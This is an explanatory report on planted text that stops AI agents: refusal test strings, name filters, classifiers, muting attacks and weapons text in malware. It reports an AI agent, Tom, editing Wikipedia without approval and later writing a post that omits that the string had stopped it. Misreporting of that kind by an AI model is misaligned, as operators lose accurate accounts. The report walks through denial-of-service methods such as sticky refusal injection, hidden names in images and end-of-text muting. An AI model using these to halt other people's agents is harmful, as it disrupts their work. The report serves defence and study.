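# Planted text that makes AI agents stop: incidents, experiments and defences

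## How text in a document can stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool (a web search, a file, an inbox, a command line), reads the result and chooses the next step, until it writes a final answer. Much of what it reads comes from people its user has never met, such as people who write web pages, send email or maintain software packages. Some of that text can stop the agent before it finishes the job, for example a name that a filter blocks, a string that a vendor set aside for testing, or a passage about weapons that triggers a refusal.

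An attacker may plant text in a document only to make an AI agent stop. This is a smaller aim than in better-known attacks, where planted text takes over the agent and makes it leak data or follow the attacker's orders.

### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request, and other agents work in much the same way. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to compare the delivery terms of three suppliers. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the clerk's request. A tokeniser converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message for the clerk, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool.

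In this case the model outputs a request for the first supplier's web page. The program fetches the page and appends its text to the prompt as a tool result. Then the program calls the model again with the instructions, the clerk's request, the model's request for the page, and the text of the page. The model's context is all the text it gets for one reply.

Codex resends the history with every call, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. A page that enters the context at step one is therefore still there at step twenty, unless the program removes it or condenses the history. Codex condenses the history once the token count passes a threshold.

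The page also arrives through a tool that the clerk has good reason to trust. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post, gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that can pass malware checks and still load a README file poisoned by a stranger. Text that gets into an agent's long-term memory lasts longer, because the agent reloads it every time it starts.

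### Five places where the run can end

A hard-coded filter is a fixed rule outside the model that reacts to an exact word or name, regardless of meaning. If the string appears in the supplier's page, or in the model's reply about the page, the rule cuts the exchange off. Outsiders usually see only the effect. Greshake, Endres and colleagues observed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, would delete an answer about bomb-making halfway through writing it. Microsoft had not published full details of how the product worked, so either a word list or a second model could explain the deletion.

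That second model would be a safety classifier, which reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check both inputs and outputs for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledges false positives. For the company's newer models, *Refusals and fallback* lists a broader set of categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general catch-all. It adds that legitimate work can also trigger a block in every category except the reasoning one. An agent's input includes each page it has fetched, so a stranger's paragraph could set off the classifier even though the clerk asked only about delivery terms. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, continuing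 with the same context brings further refusals, so a developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the block, or clear the history.

The model can also refuse without a classifier. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and a model that reads a passage on nerve agents in a tool result may write an apology instead of the comparison. Anthropic's documentation is not quite consistent about how such a refusal looks to the program. According to the page on streaming refusals, it arrives as ordinary text, whereas a classifier's block carries a code. Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5 gives both the same code and tells developers to check another field to see which classifier acted. Someone who sees only that an agent "refused" may be unable to tell whether the model or a classifier reacted.

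An error in the tokeniser or parser needs no judgement of content at all. Software has to turn the page into valid input before the model can read it, and vocabularies contain reserved markers, for example one for the end of a text. A page that spells out such a marker, or that contains malformed characters, can make carelessly written software raise an error. When input fails validation at Anthropic, the program gets an error code and no reply. (Glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model hardly saw in training, cause trouble inside the model instead.)

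Last, planted text can give the agent pointless tasks until the run uses up its time, its tokens or the number of steps it is allowed. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens for one call. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a turn, and a single enormous page can fill it faster. The agent framework Strands Agents can also stop a loop after a set number of turns, output tokens or total tokens. For tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives a default limit of ten iterations per request, after which the turn pauses and the developer's program has to resume it.

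### Present or obeyed

A trigger string works just by being present, whether or not anyone follows or understands it. One example is the test string that developers can use to provoke a refusal from Anthropic's models. A prompt injection is text in outside content that the model treats as an instruction, and it works only if the model obeys. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term *indirect* prompt injection for instructions that arrive through a document or page rather than from the person typing.

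The two mechanisms need different defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results may help a good deal against injections, but it has no effect on a filter that runs independently of the model. Stripping one known string from incoming pages will not stop injections, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

Greshake and colleagues tested an attack on Bing Chat that they called "muting". Users had reported that the chat could not repeat a certain end-of-text marker or finish a sentence with the marker in the middle. The researchers wrote a hidden instruction that told the model to begin every sentence with that marker. Bing Chat then often returned its search results as links with no text.

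The instruction is an injection, since a model that ignored it would presumably have answered as usual. The marker is a trigger, because the reply broke off mid-sentence once the marker appeared in it, whatever the sentence was about. Another version of the text disguised the marker to get it past filtering, and so depended more on the model following the instruction.

### What a stop does to the work around it

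An availability attack, or denial of service, is meant to stop or slow a system rather than steal from it or steer it. Trigger strings and injections can both serve this purpose, which may be why the literature classifies these attacks differently. Greshake and colleagues list availability as one of six threats that injections can pose, alongside information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware and manipulated content. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) puts denial of service in a separate category from prompt injection. An agent can also stop when nobody is attacking it, since an ordinary chemistry page could trigger the same classifier as a planted one.

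How much harm a stop does depends on the program around the agent. For example, an agent might do a first sorting of email attachments into malicious and harmless. If the check breaks, a mail system that delivers the attachment anyway fails open, while one that holds it until a person has looked at it fails closed.

If a system fails open when planted text stops its agent, a check is skipped and a malicious attachment can get through. If it fails closed, work stops, and anyone who can put the trigger into enough ordinary messages can hold up a company's mail without writing any malware. No default prevents both harms, so a designer can only choose the less harmful one for the task at hand.

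The program may not detect the break, though both terms assume that it does. When an Anthropic classifier refuses a request, the program receives the same HTTP success code as it would for a finished answer, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss the refusal. In a batch job, where a developer submits many requests at once, the refused item is marked "succeeded". In the company's hosted agent service, the session goes idle after a refusal, and the stop reason can be the one that normally means the model has completed its answer.

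When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the reply may be empty. In Anthropic's example, the content field is an empty list. Anthropic also describes empty replies that don't involve a refusal. These are two or three tokens long with no content, and typically follow a tool result, when the program has formatted the conversation in a way that leads the model to end its turn.

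Ordinary code handles refusals badly. The same documentation tells developers to check the stop reason every time, but its own short example of a tool loop runs any tool the model calls and returns everything else as the final response. The loop therefore returns a refusal in the same way as a completed comparison of delivery terms.

A silent stop is a third outcome, in which nobody has decided whether the system should fail open or closed. If the reply is empty, a triage program that blocks attachments only when it finds the word "malicious" will let the attachment through, while one that requires the word "harmless" will hold it back. The programmers may never have considered an empty reply. A clerk who runs two hundred supplier comparisons overnight could find only 199 in the morning, with no errors in the log.

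### Older cases

Security software had trigger strings long before language models did. In the early 1990s members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created a harmless file that scanners would treat as a virus, and the European antivirus institute EICAR published it. In *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, EICAR compares testing a scanner with a live virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. The file consists of 68 printable characters. AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, reports in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) that the file's makers wanted something a helpdesk operator could read out over the telephone.

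Under the original definition, scanners were supposed to react to any file that began with the string, and the definition did not say which files to exclude. Some products then flagged files that only contained the string somewhere inside. Later, a worm appeared whose code opened with the string, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In May 2003 EICAR and the vendors tightened the rule so that only whitespace may follow the 68 characters and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters.

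Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, showed how attackers could deliberately trigger false alarms in antivirus scanners. A signature is a pattern of bytes that a scanner uses to recognise a piece of malware. To recover signatures without seeing inside the scanner, the researchers altered one portion of a known malicious file at a time and scanned it again. If the alarm stopped, they divided that portion further to find the bytes that had triggered it. They then copied the recovered patterns into harmless programs. On average, 68% still set off the scanner, ranging from 95% for one product to 23% for another that relied more on context.

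The attacker in their scenarios never has direct access to the victim's files. A server logs the username from each failed login. If that username contains a virus signature, a scanner that deletes or quarantines infected files will remove the log, along with the traces of password guessing. An email containing a signature can make the scanner remove a mailbox that keeps all messages in one file, and a cookie's name can make it block a browser's whole cookie store. Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when Microsoft's scanner removed a Bitcoin blockchain file because it contained the signature of an old DOS virus. It remained unclear whether anyone meant it as an attack.

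An agent's context has the same weakness as that login log. It mixes strangers' text with the text that matters, and whatever inspects it may reject all of it. Wressnegger and colleagues suggested keeping content from different senders in separate files where practical. They also found that only about 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so an attacker would generally have to know which scanner the victim used.

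Greshake and colleagues brought the idea to language models. Besides muting, they tried several ways to degrade Bing Chat. In one test, they hid a short loop of instructions to carry out time-consuming tasks before answering, and the chat often timed out without a reply. In another, they hid an instruction not to use search, which the model often but not always followed. In a third, they had the model replace the letters of its own search query with lookalike characters. This made the search useless, and the chat sometimes made up an answer and cited the unrelated results as its source, so the user saw no sign of failure.

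The researchers tested Bing Chat by putting their texts in local web pages and opening them beside the chat's sidebar, to avoid exposing the public to the texts. They did not measure success rates, so the results support at most the claim that the texts often worked.

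## The names ChatGPT could not say

Bing Chat's deletions could have come from a word list or from a second model. There is much better evidence that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used a word list, which contained people's names. The list seems to have begun with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In March 2023 ChatGPT was making false claims about him, including that he had been arrested for bribery, and Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Willison reports in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that Hood settled with the company out of court.

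About a month after the threat, a reader posted comments on the technology blog Techdirt saying that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Hardly anyone noticed. At least a year before the matter reached the news, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, learned from his students that the chatbot also broke off at his name. He tells the story in a December 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025).

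### "David Mayer"

On 26 November 2024 a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT gave an error whenever it had to write "David Mayer". Hamilton (2024), in *ChatGPT "David Mayer" Glitch*, traces how the question spread. On 30 November a post on X with two screenshots of the error got more than 57,000 likes. The same day, another Reddit user found that Zittrain's name had a similar effect, and on 1 December posted a longer list that added Hood, the law professor Jonathan Turley, the CNBC news anchor David Faber and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator.

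404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that if users typed one of the names, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and the chat ended. Many people suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had arranged the block. He told the *Guardian* that he had not. By Tuesday 3 December, "David Mayer" worked again, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, but the other five names still produced the error.

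### Where the filter sat

Zittrain describes several signs that the model was working normally and that something else then cut off its reply. ChatGPT completed the answer if it included his middle initial, or if the user told it to write "banana" in place of his name. A model that had learned to avoid Zittrain as a subject would probably have refused in those cases too, whereas a rule that compares characters would let both replies through. The replies also stopped at different points, sometimes shortly before the name and sometimes after a couple of its syllables.

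Zittrain reports a common guess that OpenAI didn't want to delay every harmless answer until a safety check had finished. If so, the check runs while the reply is being displayed and withdraws the reply if it finds a problem. The amount of text displayed by then would vary, which may explain the uneven timing.

Willison adds that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps and not OpenAI's API, the interface through which other developers' programs call its models. This is probably the strongest evidence that the block was in the product around the model. It also counts against a glitch token, which some users suspected, because a fault in the model's vocabulary should have affected the API too. Besides, "David Mayer" consists of two common names that a tokeniser would normally split and that must have appeared very often in the training data.

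The filter certainly checked what ChatGPT wrote. Zittrain co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute for the study of the internet. When he asked ChatGPT who had founded it, without including his own name, it mentioned two of his colleagues but not him. When he pressed, it started again and then broke off. 404 Media reports the same error after a request to read Mayer's name from a reversed spelling, so that prompt did not contain the name in its normal form either.

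It is harder to tell whether the filter also checked the user's message, because an answer to a question about David Mayer will usually repeat the name. If the filter checks only output, a blocked name on a page the agent fetches does nothing until the model copies it into its output, for example in a summary, so an attacker would need a page on which the name is hard to leave out.

### What OpenAI said

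OpenAI told the *Guardian*, in a statement Hamilton reproduces, that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that a fix was on the way. The company told *The New York Times* that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. Its spokesman, Metin Parlak, would not comment on individual cases but said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* carries the *Times* report.

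Reporters also asked ChatGPT why it could not say the names, but its answers did not help. Its answer to *The Independent* listed privacy concerns, biased data and incomplete datasets as possible causes. Its answer to the *Times* was that it could normally mention any name, as long as nothing harmful or private was involved. If the filter sat outside the model, the model could not observe it and could only produce a plausible reason. A stopped agent's explanation of why it stopped may be unreliable for the same reason.

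Outsiders disagreed over how much they knew. Benj Edwards wrote in the technology magazine *Ars Technica* that "we know why" the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt called that claim false and said his article offered much the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards replied in the comments under the Techdirt article that the names were on a hard-coded filter, which dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and was there to stop ChatGPT from inventing false information about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. OpenAI's silence is weak support for his claim, especially since the company has declined to discuss the details.

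The quarrel arose partly because Edwards was explaining what the filter was for, while Techdirt wanted to know how each person had got onto the list. Some of the names had a plausible explanation, though nobody had one for Faber. Turley had written in 2023 that ChatGPT accused him of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, citing a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. He told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had posted about using the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to make OpenAI delete his data.

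404 Media tested whether the errors were connected to *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. It entered the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cites, and none of them caused an error. ZME Science thought a list of names for legal or privacy reasons was the most likely explanation, but objected that plenty of other people had presumably filed deletion requests too, so a request alone could not explain why the list was so short.

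Zittrain, who had met a number of OpenAI's engineers and policy staff, then asked the company. His essay in the Berkman Klein Center volume gives the fullest account of its answer. OpenAI said that only a tiny number of names were on the list, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept generating false claims about the person. It said the filter was a patch from early 2023 that had changed little since, and that it intended to build something more refined.

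This supports Edwards on the filter's purpose and approximate date. But Zittrain had never complained. Apparently, OpenAI spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and added his to the list because of what the checker saw ChatGPT make up about him. None of the theories about the lawsuit or deletion requests had predicted that, so Techdirt was right to be cautious about individual cases.

It also remains unclear which David Mayer, if any, the flag concerned. One candidate is a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, and his family told the *Times* that this had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence. Like that watch list, a filter that matches names cannot distinguish between people who share one.

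### From a stopped chat to a stopped agent

A filter like this lets strangers interrupt other people's sessions. In *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, Zoeller (2024) warned on 1 December that people could deliberately use it against others.

In one demonstration, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside placed a blocked name inside an image in lettering so faint that a person could easily miss it. When ChatGPT processed the image, the session stopped, and a user would have seen no reason for it. TechRound also reports demonstrations that hid blocked names in images as hard-to-read text. Like other trigger strings, the name needed no instruction around it, because the model only had to read and repeat it.

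The demonstration shows that the attack could work on a chat session, but none of the journalists and researchers who covered the filter reported that it had stopped a working agent. TechSpot and Entrepreneur repeat the warning from *Ars Technica* about attackers, which Entrepreneur presents as a theory. The reported sessions were chats, and in many of them the user was trying to trigger the error. The filter did not apply to OpenAI's API, so it would not have affected agents that developers had built on the API.

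After OpenAI fixed "David Mayer", Entrepreneur tried the other five names, and ChatGPT still failed on all of them. The *Times* report of 7 December 2024 also describes names that still broke the chatbot. These results are from late 2024, so they don't show whether ChatGPT still blocks those names in 2026, particularly as OpenAI had said it wanted to replace the patch.

### Word filters in coding tools

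A programming assistant reads whatever is in a project's files, including ordinary words that happen to be on a filter's list. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, checks both the programmer's text and its own suggestions against such a list. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found 1,170 entries in it, according to NYU's *Banned*. Copilot stores the words as hashes, codes computed from them, so just opening the file doesn't reveal them.

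Many of the entries are offensive terms, but the list also includes "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

Programmers ran into a similar problem with GitHub Copilot. In a GitHub discussion titled *Copilot stops working on gender*, users complain that the assistant stops making suggestions in code that contains words such as "gender" or "sex". One works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic data. Another says that Copilot shut down on most of the affected files, and calls this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented.

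These are users' own reports, and the users themselves blamed a list of banned words. Still, they are better evidence of disruption to real work than anything in the ChatGPT case. The damage was limited because the person at the keyboard could see that the suggestions had stopped and could keep typing. One user proposed adding a prefix to the offending word, but that may help only a programmer who has guessed the cause.

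The 2026 case of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began with a pricing change. People were using their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, an agent program made outside Anthropic. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes an email in which Anthropic told a subscriber that the Claude Max plan would no longer cover third-party harnesses (programs that run a model as an agent) such as OpenClaw, and that continued use would cost extra. Anthropic cited limited capacity. To enforce the rule, it needed a way to distinguish its own software's requests from those of outside tools.

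Anthropic's method affected some of its own customers, who found that the company charged them for extra usage, on top of their subscriptions, when the text "HERMES.md" appeared in a project's commit messages. These are the notes that programmers attach to each change, and Hermes is an agent program like OpenClaw. A commenter on Hacker News quotes an explanation, apparently from an Anthropic employee, that attributes the charges to the detection of third-party harnesses and the way Claude Code copies the status from git, the program that records the changes, into the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. A note about an old change thus entered the context, and a check treated it as a sign of an outside tool.

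Anthropic acknowledged the bug. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit worth a month's subscription. He also conceded that the support system had been unable to pass a bug like this to the engineers. According to another commenter, support had earlier replied that the company could not compensate customers for technical errors that caused incorrect billing.

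Users also reported that Claude Code refused requests, or charged for them differently, when a repository mentioned OpenClaw. The evidence for this is weaker, since Thariq promised refunds for the billing bug in a post that did not mention refusals.

In the Hermes case, the agent kept working and the customer paid more. Some commenters argued that Anthropic should have rejected requests from disallowed tools with a plain error, or at least told the user before changing how it billed them. An error would have alerted the customer at once, but it would also have let a file name in a commit message stop Claude Code. Strangers often write commit messages in shared projects, so an attacker could have planted the name, though nobody in the discussion reported that this had happened.

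On 14 May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that Anthropic was bringing back support for outside agent tools on its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. The company still has to work out which program sent a request under that arrangement.

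## Anthropic's refusal test string and the Wikipedia agent it stopped

Anthropic published a string intended to make its models stop, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. For several months, outsiders could also use it to stop other people's agents, as a Wikipedia editor did in March 2026.

### What the string was for

Many programs stream a model's reply, displaying or processing it piece by piece as the model writes. With the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that can cut off a streamed reply partway. The program then receives the stop reason "refusal" after any text the model has already produced. In a September 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic warned developers that no further message would follow, so they had to write their own explanation for users. Customers also paid for the tokens produced before the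 cut.

Developers had to change existing software to recognise this kind of ending. Zed (2025), which makes a code editor, added support on 23 May.

To test such a change, a developer needs to produce a refusal on demand. A prompt about weapons might trigger one, but the classifier's decision depends on the wording and could change when Anthropic updates the classifier. The documentation therefore provided a string that forced a refusal, a long run of letters and digits that nobody would type by accident. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that developers could use it to check whether their program handled a half-finished reply and a missing explanation, and whether it cleaned up the stored conversation, without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

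Anthropic told developers to use the string as their prompt, but the string also worked inside longer text. The EICAR test string once worked the same way with some antivirus products.

The refusal carried the same stop reason as one triggered by a classifier. However, recognising one exact string takes only a simple comparison, so a hard-coded filter probably detected the string and returned a classifier's response. Anthropic did not explain in its documentation how the match worked.

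### How one page could stop every later request

Suppose that in the purchasing clerk's comparison, the second supplier's web page contains the string. Once the program adds that page to the history, the API returns a refusal on the next call, perhaps with no text.

The page is still in the history, and the program sends the whole history with each new message. If the clerk types "please continue" or asks about something else, the API refuses again because the request still contains the string. Frichette calls such an injection "sticky". It lasts until someone removes the page from the history or starts a new conversation.

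How long the outage lasts therefore depends on what the program stores. An agent that starts each task with an empty context loses one task. But if an agent reloads its saved history for the next run, it can stay stopped for days, even after the supplier has deleted the string from the page.

Frichette lists several places where an attacker could put the string. A program might add the contents of a form field to its instructions, or look up answers in a collection of documents, tickets and wiki pages. The string can also arrive in tool results that contain logs or error reports. In a group chat, one participant's message becomes part of the shared history. In each case the attacker only needs permission to write somewhere the program reads.

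He also describes two uses besides causing an outage. A customer of a shared service could put the string into their own sessions so that an automated compliance check would refuse to process those sessions. Since the string worked only on Claude, an outsider who saw a product stop unexpectedly would also learn which company's model it used, which could help them prepare other attacks.

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about the problem. In January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that people could apparently stop Claude by giving it a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what the page was. Moratti expected the string to appear in malicious programs as a way to prevent analysis, and to break scrapers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) that passed text to Claude. Some developers already knew about the string. A coding session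 published on Traces shows that the agent program OpenClaw contained code for handling it when the program was still called Clawdbot.

Frichette calls the string an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude. The risk arises when developers put untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards. There is a good case for this view, because the string did what Anthropic said it would do, and a program that reset its context after a refusal, as the documentation required, would have lost one request instead of all of them.

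But an agent that reads web pages can't avoid putting strangers' text into its context. Anthropic's API treated the test string the same way whether the developer had typed it or a stranger had left it on a page. Only Anthropic could change that, for example by having developers request a test refusal in a separate field that page text never reaches. The company eventually made the string harmless for all its customers at once, so at least part of the problem was on its side.

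### Audits that end before they begin

A stop can do more harm when the agent's job is to inspect the document that contains the string. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the security and privacy researcher Olejnik considers systems in which a model reads a document and then decides which checks to run and in what order. In an automated assessment of a company's source code, for instance, the model might choose tools that compare the code with a policy and collect evidence.

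If a comment in the code contains the string, the first call to the model ends in a refusal. The model never chooses a tool, so no checks run and the system collects no evidence. The string would work just as well in a document's footer, a pasted log or a bug report.

Olejnik warns that the record of this stop can look like a normal completion. A program that accepts every finished run as an assessment could then approve a document it never examined. He advises developers to record the result as "assessment incomplete" and send the document through a separate check that does not use a language model. He also wants each item processed separately, so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch.

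He does not report a real audit that failed this way, but developers did find that common software handled refusals badly. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. In April 2026 its developers adopted a change, shown in CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming*, that marks a streamed refusal as incomplete. Presumably streamed refusals had a different status before.

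Anthropic's software for building agents also used to make refusals hard to notice. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers had to turn on partial streaming and search the individual events for a refusal. The software now puts the stop reason in the final result.

### The agent on Wikipedia

Tom is an AI agent that runs on Claude. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, operates it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* first reported Tom's activity on Wikipedia. Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

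In the first week of March 2026, the agent began editing as TomWikiAssist, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then admitted that it was an AI agent. According to Tom's *Being Flagged* (2026), it added a disclosure to its user page only after an editor warned it. The fullest outside report is *TomWikiAssist* by The Wikipedian, a site that covers Wikipedia.

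English Wikipedia requires bots to get approval, and this one had none. An editor put Anthropic's string on the account's talk page, where users leave each other messages, with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". The agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account, but blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages.

The agent worked through a scheduled program, called the runner on its blog. Tom's *What Pausing Tells You* (2026), posted on 8 March, says that the runner used Wikipedia, Gmail, GitHub, the blog and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every run fetched the talk page and then failed.

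The cause was hard to find because the logs showed usage policy violations instead of errors. That suggested the agent had done something forbidden, and editing someone else's website unsupervised was an obvious candidate. The first attempted fix was therefore to remove the Wikipedia goal from the runner's tasks, but the violations continued after the runner restarted.

The whole runner was then paused for twelve hours, and there were no violations in that time. This proved that the runner was the source, though any of the sites it used could still have been responsible. The result narrowed the search enough for Jacobs and the agent to find the string on the talk page.

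Tom writes in *The Refusal String Attack* that the runner's context still contained the string from earlier runs, so Jacobs had to clear it as well as change the code to replace the string before it reached the model. This probably explains why the first fix failed. If the runner reloaded that context each time, it would have kept failing without visiting Wikipedia again. Another possibility is that some other part of the runner still fetched the talk page after the goal was gone.

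The same post says that the search took twelve hours of debugging. The post of 8 March gives twelve hours only as the length of the pause, so both posts may be referring to the same twelve hours, and the time from the first failed run to the fix may have been longer.

The string stopped the agent's work on Wikipedia, and presumably its email and GitHub work too, because the same runner handled all three and the string was now in the stored context. The editor who posted it may not have known that the agent did anything besides edit Wikipedia.

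### The second attempt

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the account was for. The agent answered at length a day later and named its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct, calling the string targeted interference with its ability to take part in the discussion. Administrators then took away its access to the talk page.

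The Wikipedian reports that the editor checked the agent's code history on GitHub and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. This is the best evidence that the string caused the first silence, since the same string no longer worked on the same agent after the change.

The agent's own posts are less reliable on this point. In *The Interrogation*, Tom (2026) wrote on 12 March that the string had no effect on its responses. That was true by then, but the post omits that the string had stopped every run a few days earlier. It also calls the string a prompt injection, though the string contained no instruction for the model to follow.

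On 13 March the agent's GitHub account proposed adding a filter to NanoClaw, the program it ran on. (The Wikipedian names OpenClaw instead, but the agent's blog and this proposal point to NanoClaw.) In the proposal, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, clawtom (2026) claimed that the filter had caught the string in the live attack. A reviewer found that the submitted version did nothing, because it returned the cleaned text under field names that the software ignored, so the original text still reached the model. The agent corrected the mistake the next day. The second attempt on Wikipedia probably failed because of Jacobs' own change, which according to Tom was in NanoClaw's main session.

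Outside reports confirm that the string was planted, that the agent went silent the first time and that the second attempt failed. The misleading logs, the wrong fix and the twelve hours are described only on the agent's blog. The blog could be wrong, since a language model can write a convincing explanation for a fault it has misunderstood, and some Wikipedia editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be a bot. But its story is more believable because the first account of the debugging appeared on 8 March, before the second attempt and the press coverage, and fits Anthropic's description of how refusals persist.

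### Other uses of the string

A second live case was a public contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant, Fiu, and try to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. According to Willison (2026), the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts.

Some participants stopped it. Toolhalla's *Prompt Injection Deployment Boundary Checklist* (2026), which summarises Irarrázaval's account, reports that they sent a refusal-trigger string. The API returned a refusal, which broke the program that processed the emails. Toolhalla does not identify the string, but its effect matches that of Anthropic's. OpenClaw's existing code for handling Anthropic's string evidently did not protect this setup.

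The model was instructed never to reveal credentials or run commands from an email, and it followed those instructions through thousands of attempts to change its behaviour. The instructions did not protect against a string that stopped the API from answering.

Irarrázaval had also changed his program to process each email in a fresh context, because obvious attacks early in a batch were making the assistant more suspicious of later messages. This should also have kept a refusal from carrying over to the next email, but the rest of the program could still fail if it received a refusal instead of an answer.

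Frichette also lists a sighting of the string in malware under the name "vibe reversing", which presumably means taking a program apart by giving most of the work to an AI model. If an analyst gave such a file to Claude, the string could have ended the session, much as Moratti had predicted. Frichette's entry is evidence that someone planted the string in malware, but he does not describe a case in which it prevented an analysis.

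A commenter on Hacker News said that models ignored refusal strings and injected instructions in capture-the-flag contests, where participants solve security puzzles. The commenter had seen many challenges that included such text. The comment dates from around 1 May 2026, when at least one Claude model no longer reacted to Anthropic's string, so the attempts might have worked earlier.

Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own writing. In *Blocking Claude*, Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as Aphyr, describes adding it to every page of his blog.

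Anthropic had also documented a test string for what it calls redacted thinking. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic sometimes returns part of it in a hidden form that programs must be able to handle. Olejnik lists both this string and the refusal string as reserved triggers. Frichette tried the redacted thinking string on several models and found that it did not reliably work as documented. Even when it worked, it should only have hidden some of the reasoning, so it was a much poorer way to stop an agent than the refusal string.

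### What changed in May 2026

In the same Hacker News discussion, another commenter had tried the refusal string on Claude Opus 4.7. The model continued the conversation and could repeat the string back. Frichette now marks his page as deprecated and states that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. A 13 May copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer provides the string.

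The patch removed the attacker's most convenient tool. Before it, anyone could copy the string from a public page and expect it to stop Claude every time, without knowing anything about Anthropic's classifiers or writing about weapons. Copies that remain on websites and in code should no longer stop Claude. An agent may still be unable to read a page that contains the string if its developers wrote a filter that rejects the whole page instead of removing the string.

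Developers also lost a simple test that showed them what the real API would send when it refused a request. They can write code that imitates a refusal, but this checks only the kind of refusal they already expect.

The patch did not change what happens after a genuine refusal. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic still tells developers to reset the context. If a passage on a web page triggers an ordinary classifier and the program keeps that page in its history, the agent can get stuck as Tom did.

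Finding the cause of a refusal should be somewhat easier now, because refusals come with a category, such as cyber harm, and a short explanation, which earlier versions lacked. An operator could see from these what kind of material triggered the classifier, but not necessarily which page contained it, and Tom's operator had five services to search.

An attacker who wants the same effect today has to find text that a classifier will flag as dangerous. Olejnik noted this alternative while the string still worked, but considered it less predictable because the result depends on Anthropic's policy and the surrounding text.

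## Weapons text in malicious code: the Hades packages and GuardBreaker

In June 2026, soon after Anthropic had made its test string harmless, security companies reported malware with a less exact trigger. Its developers had put text about nuclear and biological weapons at the top of a malicious file, apparently so that a language model inspecting the file would refuse to continue. In late August, the security company ESET reported similar text in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine.

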